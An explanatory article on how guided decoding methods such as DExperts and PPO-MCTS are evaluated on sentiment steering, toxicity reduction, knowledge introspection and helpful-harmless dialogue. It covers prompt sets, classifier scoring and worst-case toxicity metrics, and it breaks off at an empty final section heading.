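# How guided decoding is evaluated: sentiment steering, toxicity reduction, knowledge introspection and helpful-harmless dialogue

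## What guided decoding is and what its evaluation must show

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model as it writes, without retraining it. A separate scoring function influences which word comes next. The appeal is mainly that retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, while a scoring function can be small and easy to swap. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers settled on four tasks for testing whether the steering works: changing the sentiment of a text, avoiding toxic text, generating facts that help to answer questions, and giving helpful and harmless replies in conversation. Most of these early experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, or models of roughly the same class.

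### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A decoding method then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The text the model adds to a prompt is called the continuation.

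Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "terrible" with a logit of 2.0, "fine" with 1.0 and "wonderful" with 0.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%.

Decoding methods that look for the most probable text, such as always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), work badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a large GPT-2 model the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts in play, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. With pure sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, it drifted into nonsense about Bolivian cattle. They attributed the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens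 that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail the text.

Nucleus sampling, their remedy, cuts off the tail by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from the set. With p = 0.8, the soup example keeps "terrible" and "fine", which together have 86%, and rescales them to 73% and 27%, so "wonderful" can no longer occur. With p = 0.9, all three stay. The set grows when the model spreads its probability widely and shrinks when one or two tokens dominate, whereas the older top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens. Temperature, another common adjustment, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities if the constant is above one and sharpens them if it is below one.

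### Adding a goal

All of these rules use only the model's own probabilities. Guided decoding adds a judgement about the goal. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as steering a language model with an auxiliary function that evaluates the unfinished text against some goal. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of the field, defines it more formally as using a guidance function to adjust the model's next-token probabilities according to a control condition. The survey classes methods that contrast two models' predictions separately, as contrastive decoding. A wider sense that includes them is more useful for discussing evaluation, because both kinds of method face the same tests. Guided decoding here means any generation in which a scoring function influences the choice of tokens without retraining the model. The model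 being steered is called the base model, and the comparison is the same model without guidance.

### DExperts: two small models pull on a large one

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*. It runs three language models side by side on the same text. The base model supplies logits z. An expert, which the researchers fine-tuned on text with the desired property, supplies z⁺. An anti-expert, fine-tuned on text with the opposite property, supplies z⁻. The next token comes from the probabilities

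softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is the guidance signal. It is positive for tokens that the expert scores higher than the anti-expert does, negative for tokens it scores lower, and near zero where the two agree. They usually agree on words like "the", so the base model determines most of the grammar. The constant α sets the strength of the steering, and when α is zero the base model alone determines the output.

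Take the soup again, with the aim of a positive continuation and invented logits for the two helper models:

| Next token | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z⁺ − z⁻ | Base model alone | α = 1 | α = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 63% | 27% | 1% |
| fine | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 23% | 27% | 6% |
| wonderful | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 14% | 45% | 93% |

At α = 1, the new logit for "wonderful" is 0.5 + 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.5, and the new logit for "terrible" is 2.0 + 1 × (0.0 − 1.0) = 1.0. Liu and colleagues used α = 3.2 for sentiment. With α = −3.2, the same pair of models steers towards negative text. For toxicity, they used α = 2.0.

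Equivalently, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for that token, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A token therefore scores well only if the base model gives it a reasonable probability and the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

DExperts applies the nucleus cut to the base model's logits before adding the guidance, so a token outside the base model's nucleus cannot be sampled, however high its probability under the expert. In the soup example, p = 0.8 would have excluded "wonderful" at any value of α. The cut helps fluency by keeping out strange words, but it also limits steering on prompts where the base model leaves few suitable tokens in the nucleus.

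### PPO-MCTS: searching ahead with a value model

DExperts compares candidates one token at a time, without estimating what text each might lead to. The method of Liu, Cohen and colleagues does estimate this, using a scoring function from reinforcement learning. In that training, a language model (the "policy") writes complete texts, and a reward model scores each one for the desired property. The training algorithm then raises the probability of tokens that led to good scores. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also penalises the policy for every token on which it departs from the original model's probabilities, so that it doesn't drift into producing odd text that happens to score well.

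PPO also trains a second network, the value model. Given an unfinished text, it predicts the reward the finished text will get if the current policy completes it, minus the penalties still to come. During training, PPO uses this prediction as a baseline and reinforces tokens that lead to better results than predicted. Most people delete the value model after training and keep only the policy, hence the paper's title. But the value model suits guided decoding, which has to score unfinished texts. A reward model has usually been trained on complete texts, so it has little basis for scoring a fragment such as "The soup was not".

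Like DExperts, the simplest use of a value model multiplies each candidate's base probability by a factor. Here the factor is e^(βV), where V is the value of the text with that candidate added and β sets the strength. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to newer models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, but only at the steps where the base model is most uncertain about the next token.

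PPO-MCTS combines the value model with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Before choosing each token, it builds a tree in which each node is a partial text and each branch adds one token. The tree grows through repeated simulations, each with four steps.

*Select.* Starting from the current text, the search moves down the tree, at each node taking the token a with the highest value of

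Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

until it reaches a node that it has not explored. Here s is the partial text at the node and s′ the text after adding a. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how well things turn out after a, p(a | s) is the policy's probability for a, and N counts visits. The constant c weighs curiosity against known results. Suppose c is 8, as in the sentiment experiments, and the current node has had nine visits. A token with probability 0.5 and six visits of its own gets a bonus of 8 × 0.5 × 3/7, about 1.7. One with probability 0.2 and two visits gets 8 × 0.2 × 3/3 = 1.6. If their Q values were equal, the search would take the more probable token. If the less probable one has a clearly better Q, the search goes there instead.

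*Expand.* The policy computes its probabilities at the newly reached node, and the k most probable tokens become unexplored branches.

In the *evaluate* step, the value model scores the partial text at that node. If the text has ended, the true reward can replace the prediction, but Liu and colleagues used the value model in the sentiment, toxicity and knowledge tasks because they did not assume access to the final scorer during decoding. The Q of each new branch starts at the node's value. Starting it at zero, the standard choice, nearly stopped the search from exploring, because values in these models can reach the tens.

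In the backup step, the search updates every node on the path back to the root. The Q of each branch becomes the step's reward (the penalty for departing from the original model) plus a discount factor times the mean value of the node below. The mean value of each node becomes the average of its branches' Q values, weighted by visits. Every visit count on the path goes up by one.

After the simulations, the decoder samples a token with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the token's number of visits and τ is a temperature. If 50 simulations visit three candidates 30, 15 and 5 times, their probabilities at τ = 1 are 60%, 30% and 10%. At τ = 2, the starting value in the sentiment experiments, they are 47%, 33% and 19%, which gives more varied text. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most visited token approaches 100%. Visit counts are a steadier guide than raw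 value estimates, because a candidate collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search expands the tree below it.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", where the goal is a positive continuation. The policy on its own ranks "bad" highest, and the sentence turns out negative. After the search, "person" has the most visits, and the sentence ends positively. By the paper's naive estimate, PPO-MCTS takes 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, where S is the number of simulations per token, or up to 100 times as long at S = 50. It can save some of that time by reusing part of each tree for the next token.

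### Where the four tasks came from

The toxicity test is the oldest of the four. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and used the first halves as prompts, to measure how often language models completed them with something offensive. The DExperts paper took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from this collection. It also built the sentiment test from another 100,000 prompts from the same web corpus. In the hard version of that test, the method must produce a positive continuation for a prompt that the base model nearly always continues negatively, or the reverse.

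*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) adopted both tests. Quark is a training method, not a form of guided decoding, but the paper made two lasting additions. It included a PPO-trained model among the baselines, and it used the automatic scorers as the reward during training.

Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) introduced knowledge introspection in *Rainier*. Their model, also called Rainier, reads a multiple-choice question and writes a short statement of fact that might help answer it. For a riddle about something that causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, it wrote that garlic is a strong-smelling food. A separate question-answering model, which the researchers left unchanged, then reads the question and the statement and chooses an answer. The reward depends on whether the statement moves that model towards the right answer.

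The dialogue data came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. A reward model trained on these choices predicts which reply people would prefer.

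The 2023 paper on PPO-MCTS combined the four tasks in one evaluation, probably because each already had a PPO-trained policy or an obvious way to get one. The table shows the paper's set-up and adds the expert ratings from Rainier for the knowledge task.

| Task | Prompts | Automatic goal score | Other automatic measures | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | Web text that leads towards the opposite sentiment | Share of 25 continuations per prompt that a sentiment classifier accepts | Perplexity; dist-2 and dist-3 | Which of two continuations has more of the desired sentiment, is more grammatical and coherent, and follows better from the prompt |
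| Toxicity reduction | RealToxicityPrompts | Highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts | Perplexity; dist-2 and dist-3 | Which of two is less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable; then fluency and relevance as above |
| Knowledge introspection | Questions from five commonsense test sets | Accuracy of a fixed question-answering model that receives the generated statement | None | In Rainier only: whether a statement is relevant, factually correct and helpful |
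| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Conversations from Anthropic's preference data | Average score from the reward model | None | Pairs of replies, reported as a win rate |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, and evaluators treat text with lower perplexity as more fluent. Dist-n measures variety by counting different n-word sequences. The toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, Google's commercial toxicity detector.

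Parts of this evaluation setup are still used with newer models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses RealToxicityPrompts and compares its method with DExperts, now with Llama 3.1 as the base model, and with simply asking for the desired property in the prompt. It uses another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge.

### What an evaluation has to establish

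A rise in the goal score is necessary but not sufficient to show that a guided decoding method works. A method that answered every prompt with "What a wonderful day!" would be useless, yet it would score close to 100% on positive sentiment.

An evaluation must also state the baseline from which it measures the rise. The DExperts experiments started from GPT-2 Large as OpenAI released it, with no training towards the goal. The PPO-MCTS experiments started from a policy that PPO had already trained for the property under test, so the search had to improve on that training. Both papers report gains on tasks with the same names, but they measure those gains from different baselines, so comparing the percentages directly is misleading.

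The text must also remain fluent and relevant to its prompt, and steered text can fail at this even when it scores well on the goal. When Liu and colleagues generated text from their sentiment experts alone, without the base model, the outputs did fairly well on sentiment but tended to turn every subject towards films, because the experts had been trained on film reviews. Perplexity may catch some of this, but none of the automatic measures in the table directly tests whether a continuation follows from its prompt, so the human comparisons for sentiment and toxicity include a separate question about it. Style matters less in the knowledge task, where a clumsy statement is acceptable if it leads to the right answer, although a false statement that does so is harder to excuse.

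The hardest thing to show is that the guidance itself produced the gain. PPO-MCTS uses far more computation per token than plain sampling, so a better score might reflect only the extra computation. Extra computation can also improve text in other ways, such as sampling many complete outputs and keeping the one a scorer ranks highest (best-of-n), or training the policy for longer. Liu and colleagues ran both comparisons on the sentiment task. They also tested two variants of their method, one that replaced the value model with the reward model and one that kept the value model but dropped the tree search.

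Scores can also mislead when the classifier that supplied the reward in training grades the final outputs, as in the sentiment and toxicity tests from Quark onwards, because a system can learn to score well by exploiting that classifier's quirks. Liu and colleagues tested for this in Rainier by giving its statements to question-answering models that were not used in its training. In 2026, Hu and colleagues took a similar precaution by grading outputs with a different reward model from the one used to train their value model.

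## Sentiment steering: the prompts, the classifier and the success rate

The sentiment test measures whether a method can steer a text away from the sentiment it would otherwise have. This requires prompts for which the usual sentiment of the model's output is already known. For the DExperts experiments, Liu and colleagues ran the base model many times on prompts from ordinary web text and sorted the prompts by the sentiment of the outputs.

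### Choosing the prompts

They started from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences, cut each sentence in half as RealToxicityPrompts does, and kept first halves of 4 to 10 tokens. From these they drew 100,000 prompts at random. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of each, and a sentiment classifier from the AI company Hugging Face labelled every continuation positive or negative. The count of positive labels determined which test set, if any, a prompt could enter:

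| Test set | Prompts | Positive continuations out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5,000 | 12 or 13 |
| Negative | 2,500 | 0 |
| Positive | 2,500 | 24 or 25 |

These names describe the sentiment of GPT-2's continuations, not of the prompt itself. "Trust in automation can only evolve from" is one of the neutral prompts. A prompt would also count as neutral if half its continuations were strongly positive and half strongly negative. The rule for positive prompts is slightly looser, perhaps because fewer prompts led to mostly positive continuations than to mostly negative ones.

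The base model already succeeds about half the time on a neutral prompt, so a method only has to raise that rate. On a negative prompt, GPT-2 failed all 25 times. For example, after the invented prompt "The flood destroyed the", the next words almost have to name something the flood destroyed, so any positive turn must come later in a continuation of only about 20 tokens.

### The success rate

At test time, each method writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The success rate is

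continuations with the target label ÷ (25 × number of prompts)

For the 2,500 negative prompts, the denominator is 62,500, so an average of nine successes per prompt gives 36%. A method that succeeds every time on 36% of the prompts and never on the rest could also get this result. The success rate also counts a faintly positive sentence the same as an ecstatic one.

The table gives results from the three papers that established the test. The DExperts and Quark papers report the share of positive text for both positive and negative steering, so their figures for negative steering are converted here to the share of negative text. GeDi, an earlier guided decoding method, uses a small language model trained on labelled text to estimate how likely each candidate token is to lead to the desired class.

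| Method | Results published | Negative prompts, steered positive | Positive prompts, steered negative | Neutral prompts, steered positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 2021 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| GeDi | 2021 | 26.8% | 60.4% | 86.0% |
| DExperts | 2021 | 36.4% | 64.0% | 94.5% |
| PPO | 2022 | 43.1% | 67.8% | 94.1% |
| Quark | 2022 | 46.6% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Model before PPO | 2023 | 22.6% | not reported | not reported |
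| PPO, retrained | 2023 | 52.4% | 65.3% | not reported |
| PPO-MCTS | 2023 | 86.7% | 91.1% | not reported |

By 2022, the neutral prompts barely separated the methods, with DExperts, PPO and Quark all within a point of each other. The negative prompts separate them much better. Steering towards negative text is also easier than steering towards positive text for every steered method in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning a positive opening negative is easier than the reverse, though readers may find the negative turn unexpected.

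Quark's lead of 3.4 percentage points over PPO is probably not due to the choice of prompts, because with 2,500 prompts the standard error from that choice is at most one point. But Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training with enough random seeds to estimate how much the result varies from run to run, so the lead could still be due to a lucky training run.

DExperts and Quark are also not directly comparable. DExperts learned from fewer than 5,000 movie reviews for each sentiment. Quark trained on 85,000 prompts from the same web collection as the test prompts, and its reward came from the classifier used in the test.

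### Two different starting points

The 2023 figures come from a new PPO model that Liu and colleagues trained for the PPO-MCTS experiments. Two features of the earlier PPO training would have kept the search from correctly combining the value model's predictions with the penalties for departing from the original model. Reward whitening rescales the rewards in each training batch by a factor that is unknown later, and an adaptive penalty coefficient changes the strength of the penalty during training. Liu and colleagues switched both off and trained for 100 steps, aiming to match the earlier performance.

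They describe the result as similar. The scores for negative steering are close, at 65.3% for the new model and 67.8% for the original PPO model. For positive steering, the new model scores 52.4% and the original 43.1%, a gap nearly three times as large as Quark's lead over the original. The changed training settings may explain this gap, but the scores for GPT-2 Large, the model before PPO, suggest that something else differed too. It scored 22.6% on negative prompts in their evaluation and exactly zero in the DExperts paper.

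GPT-2's score of zero on the negative prompts is partly a result of how the prompts were selected. Its three scores all lie within the limits set by the sorting rule, so they probably come from the same continuations used to sort the prompts. Fresh samples would score a little higher, because a prompt with a 5% chance of a positive continuation has a 28% chance of producing 25 negative ones in a row (0.95 to the power of 25), and some such prompts must have ended up in the negative set. At a 20% chance per continuation, a run of 25 negatives happens less than once in 200 tries, so resampling can explain a few points but hardly 22.6.

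A small change in scoring could explain more of the difference. If the classifier reads only the continuation, a positive continuation passes even after a negative prompt. If it also reads the prompt, the continuation has to outweigh the prompt's negative sentiment. Sampling settings or the choice of test prompts could also have shifted the score. Whatever the cause, PPO-MCTS's 86.7% is more safely compared with other results in the 2023 paper, where PPO training adds about 30 points to the base model's score and the search adds another 34. Crowdworkers also preferred the sentiment of PPO-MCTS outputs to that of outputs from PPO alone, although by smaller margins.

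### What the classifier measures

The DExperts paper says the classifier was trained on SST-5, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in which people rated movie reviews on a five-point scale. The Quark and PPO-MCTS papers say it is DistilBERT, a small model, trained on the two-label version, SST-2. All three papers probably refer to the same classifier. Either way, it was trained on opinions about films, while OpenWebText contains all kinds of web writing. A plain report of a funeral, for example, may express no opinion despite its sad subject, but the classifier still has to label it positive or negative.

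In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested the DistilBERT classifier outside film, on Yelp reviews, and it labelled 90.5% of them correctly. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 88% of the positive reviews, and about 8% of the negative ones, as positive. At those rates, a method that wrote only positive text would score 88%. Quark scored higher, 95% on neutral prompts, so steered text must be easier for the classifier to recognise as positive than real reviews are, presumably because it is blunter. Ending a grim sentence on a quietly hopeful note might therefore score lower on this test than adding "amazing".

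The positive expert from DExperts, which drifted towards films when used alone, is a clearer warning against relying only on the success rate. It scored 43.8% on negative prompts, compared with 36.4% for DExperts itself, which would make it the best method in the paper at the hardest part of the task. But its perplexity was 64.3, compared with 45.8 for DExperts, which suggests a problem with the text.

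DExperts may have benefited from learning sentiment on the same kind of reviews as the classifier. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a test on GeDi, whose guiding model had learned from IMDb reviews. When they retrained that model on SST-5, GeDi's performance fell by one or two percent, so matching the classifier's training data did not help it. DExperts could still have benefited, because it uses the data differently.

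Short continuations are also hard to score. A twenty-token limit may cut a sentence off before its overall sentiment is clear, so a continuation can count as positive because of "a wonderful career" when the next word would have been "until" and the rest would have reversed the meaning. Mixed sentiment is hard to score too. "The staff were kind, but the treatment failed" contains both praise and bad news, and a single label can reflect only one of them.

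A continuation can also contradict its prompt and still count as a success. If the prompt is "The company fired half its workers" and the method adds "and everyone was delighted with the beautiful result", the classifier may well accept it, since it only labels sentiment. Hard prompts make this failure more likely, because an abrupt reversal is often the quickest way to the target label. The DExperts paper includes a milder example. Under strong negative steering, its model continued a neutral prompt about trust in automation with "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". The continuation is negative and roughly on topic, but it doesn't make sense as something trust would evolve from.

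### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original test. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports that NeuroSteer, which steers by amplifying features inside the model, reached 99.19% positive text on negative prompts, against 57.26% for the best baseline. At that strength, its perplexity was 125.80, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2. The compared methods also used models of different sizes, so the gain can't be credited to the steering technique alone. A success rate this close to 100% leaves almost no room to distinguish future methods by their scores on negative prompts, and the drawbacks of steering now appear almost entirely in other measures, such as perplexity.

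Lorandi and Belz re-ran existing systems under common conditions, using three sentiment classifiers and four sets of prompts, including the 5,000 neutral ones from OpenWebText. Averaged over all the prompts, GeDi scored 95.0% with DistilBERT, 97.6% with a second classifier trained on SST-2, and 81.0% with one trained on Yelp reviews. Another system, Prior CTG, scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three, so which system scored higher depended on the classifier. The Yelp classifier came from the same earlier work as Prior CTG, which may have favoured that system. It also labelled too few texts as positive, missing 27% of the positive reviews in a separate check.

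The most surprising result in the re-run was for DExperts, which scored 50.5%, down from 95.4% in the original paper on the same neutral prompts. Each system wrote one positive and one negative text per prompt, so a system that ignored the instruction would average 50%. DExperts scored about 50% with all three classifiers, which strongly suggests that its steering had no effect. The choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the drop. The prompts don't either, since another system, DisCup, scored 92.2% on them, close to its published 94.3%.

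The same comparison included large chat models that received only a written instruction. Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023, averaged 90.7% with no examples in its prompt, about level with GeDi's 91.2%. Steering neutral openings therefore no longer needs special decoding.

Other studies change the task. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) keeps the first 32 tokens of an IMDb movie review and requires a continuation with the opposite sentiment. A classifier built for tweets then scores the continuation. The prompts are longer and express a definite opinion to reverse, but the classifier again doesn't match the text.

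Averages can also mislead when a system must control two properties at once, because the average success rate can be much higher than the share of texts that satisfy both. Lorandi and Belz tested systems on controlling sentiment and one of four topics together. Prior CTG got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts satisfied both. Multi CTG averaged 37.5% but got both right only 12.5% of the time, the same one in eight that guessing would give.

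The success rate treats all positive text alike, although a customer-service reply and an advertisement may need to be positive to different degrees. Graded control addresses this problem by targeting a specific degree of sentiment. In *SENSESHIFT* (2026), the task is to write a sentence that matches a sentiment target on a continuous scale from −1 to 1 and fits the surrounding text.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, developed a way to score how well models control the degree of qualities such as humour and politeness, though not sentiment. They prompted models to write at five levels of a quality, had GPT-4.1 compare the five outputs in pairs, and calculated the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged one. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For humour in stories, an 11-billion-parameter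 Llama 3.2 model scored 0.81. When the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness, its score fell to 0.36, while Qwen3-14B's fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The measure would work equally well for guided decoding, with steering strength replacing the written instruction. But it depends only on the order, so five barely funny outputs would still score 1 if each was slightly funnier than the last.

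## Toxicity reduction: RealToxicityPrompts and its worst-case scores

The sentiment test measures how often steering succeeds across all continuations. The main toxicity scores instead depend on the worst of 25 continuations, because one insult can do harm even if the other 24 are fine. These worst-case scores are easy to misread, and they change with the number of continuations.

### The prompts

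Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a random sample would contain few. Gehman and colleagues therefore scored sentences from OpenWebText with the Perspective API and took 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. A higher score means the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic, not that the text is more severe, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

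Gehman and colleagues cut the sentences in half and scored each half separately. About 22,000 of the first halves scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic prompts. The other 77,000 count as non-toxic. Half of the original sentences scored above 0.5 as a whole, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of sentences that the classifier scored as toxic.

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Their best-known finding is that 44% to 60% of the non-toxic prompts, depending on the model, led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic prompts, the range was 82% to 90%. These figures count prompts that produced any toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so they don't measure how much of the models' text was toxic.

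Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 non-toxic prompts because they wanted to study cases where a user receives harmful text unexpectedly. Toxic prompts would also have made the results harder to interpret, since a natural continuation of an insult is likely to be insulting too. Even this smaller set requires 250,000 continuations per method.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a method writes n continuations for each of N prompts, and t(p, i) is the toxicity score of continuation i of prompt p. The two standard measures and the plain toxic fraction are:

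expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)

toxicity probability = number of prompts with maxᵢ t(p, i) ≥ 0.5 ÷ N

toxic fraction = number of continuations with t(p, i) ≥ 0.5 ÷ (N × n)

Here is an invented example with four prompts and five continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | Number at or above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.12 | 0 |
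| B | 0.10, 0.62, 0.15, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 |
| C | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25, 0.48, 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| D | 0.70, 0.20, 0.90, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.90 | 3 |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.12 + 0.62 + 0.48 + 0.90) ÷ 4 = 0.53. Two of the four prompts have at least one toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 50%. Four of the 20 continuations are toxic, so the toxic fraction is 20%.

If a method removed two of the three toxic continuations of prompt D but left the one scored 0.90, the toxic fraction would fall to 10% and the other two measures would not change. If the highest score for prompt C rose from 0.48 to 0.50, the toxicity probability would rise to 75%, while the expected maximum toxicity would increase by only 0.005.

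### How the number of samples changes the score

If each continuation of a prompt has a chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1% and n = 25, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

| Chance per continuation | 3 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
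| 5% | 14% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of texts generated. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, Gehman and colleagues measured 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

In Gehman and colleagues' comparison, PPLM, a guided decoding method that adjusts the model's internal activations, reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 17%. But because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, compared with 25 for the other methods. With 25, PPLM's toxicity probability could have been as high as 37%. It would still have reduced toxicity, but perhaps by much less than reported.

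A worst-case measure is right when rare failures matter, as they do for a system that answers millions of people. If one continuation in a thousand is toxic, a million continuations will include about a thousand toxic ones, which an average toxicity score could easily hide. A worst-case measure also suits a product that shows several suggestions at once, provided that n matches the number shown.

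However, the measure exaggerates the risk for someone who reads a single continuation. With 25 samples per prompt, a toxicity probability of 52% could mean that as few as 2.1% of all continuations are toxic, if each affected prompt has only one, or as many as 52%, if all 25 are toxic. Classifier errors also add up across the 25 samples. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations at random, 22% of prompts will appear to produce toxic text even if the model never does.

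On very risky prompts, the toxicity probability can also hide progress. If a third of a prompt's continuations are toxic, halving that share only lowers the chance that at least one of 25 sampled continuations is toxic from nearly 100% to 99%.

Less varied text can lower worst-case scores without making the average continuation safer. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is about 22% when they are independent, but only 1% when a method repeats the same continuation 25 times. This is one reason to read toxicity scores alongside a diversity measure.

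### Results from 2021 to 2023

The table shows the main results on non-toxic prompts. DAPT continues GPT-2's training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus.

| Method | Results published | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 2021 | 0.527 | 52.0% |
| PPLM | 2021 | 0.520 | 51.8% |
| DAPT | 2021 | 0.428 | 36.0% |
| GeDi | 2021 | 0.363 | 21.7% |
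| DExperts | 2021 | 0.314 | 12.8% |
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| PPO, retrained | 2023 | 0.188 | not reported |
| PPO, retrained, with best-of-20 | 2023 | 0.178 | not reported |
| PPO-MCTS | 2023 | 0.124 | not reported |

PPLM had almost no effect here, although Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 prompts and had to retrain its classifier for the larger GPT-2 model.

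Most of DExperts' reduction in toxicity comes from the anti-expert, which was trained on about 160,000 toxic comments. The non-toxic expert alone had a toxicity probability of 46.4%, barely better than GPT-2. Using the anti-expert, with the base model in place of the expert, brought this down to 19.1%. In the sentiment test, by contrast, the positive expert alone had a higher success rate on negative prompts than the full method. One likely reason for the difference is that avoiding toxicity mostly means avoiding a small set of words and attitudes, which an anti-expert can identify directly. Even with an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments, DExperts roughly matched GeDi.

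PPO and Quark did much better, but, as in the sentiment test, Lu and colleagues trained them on prompts from the same collection, with the test's scorer as the reward. The improvement carried over to a different kind of prompt, openings for creative stories, where Quark had a toxicity probability of 1.8%, compared with 15.6% for DExperts and 61.0% for GPT-2. This was not an independent check, because Perspective was still the scorer.

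For PPO-MCTS, Liu and colleagues again started from their own PPO model. It scored 0.188, which was 0.03 lower than the original PPO model and a larger improvement than Quark's over that model. The search reduced the score to 0.124, a relative drop of 34%. Best-of-20, which used the value model to choose among 20 complete continuations, reduced it by only 5%.

PPO-MCTS lowered the expected maximum toxicity by 0.064. If the retrained PPO model has about the same toxicity probability as the original, 4.4%, then removing every toxic continuation could lower the expected maximum by at most 0.044, so some of the drop must have come from text that already scored below 0.5. The paper doesn't report the toxicity probability, which would show how many prompts stopped producing toxic text.

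Selecting among complete texts works far better when the base model has not already learned to avoid toxicity. Welbl and colleagues drew up to four continuations from a 1.4-billion-parameter model and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as clearly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. On non-toxic prompts, this cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 5%. The DExperts experiments used a different base model and prompt sample, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the filter is clearly a strong alternative to guided decoding.

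### What a 20-token limit does

Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can end the text partway through a word. If the model was about to write "assistant", the text may end in "ass", and the classifier may flag a harmless sentence as toxic. Welbl and colleagues identified this problem and warned that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge toxicity.

They repeated their evaluation with up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end. The scores fell, even though longer texts offer more opportunities for toxicity. For the unfiltered model on non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability dropped from 44% to 37%. For a model trained only on web pages with Perspective scores of at most 0.1, it dropped from 20% to 6%.

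The rerun changed both the length and the ending, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from split words. But false alarms would explain why the relative drop was larger for the filtered model, since they make up a larger share of flagged texts when real toxicity is rare. A 20-token limit may therefore make successful methods look worse than they are.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

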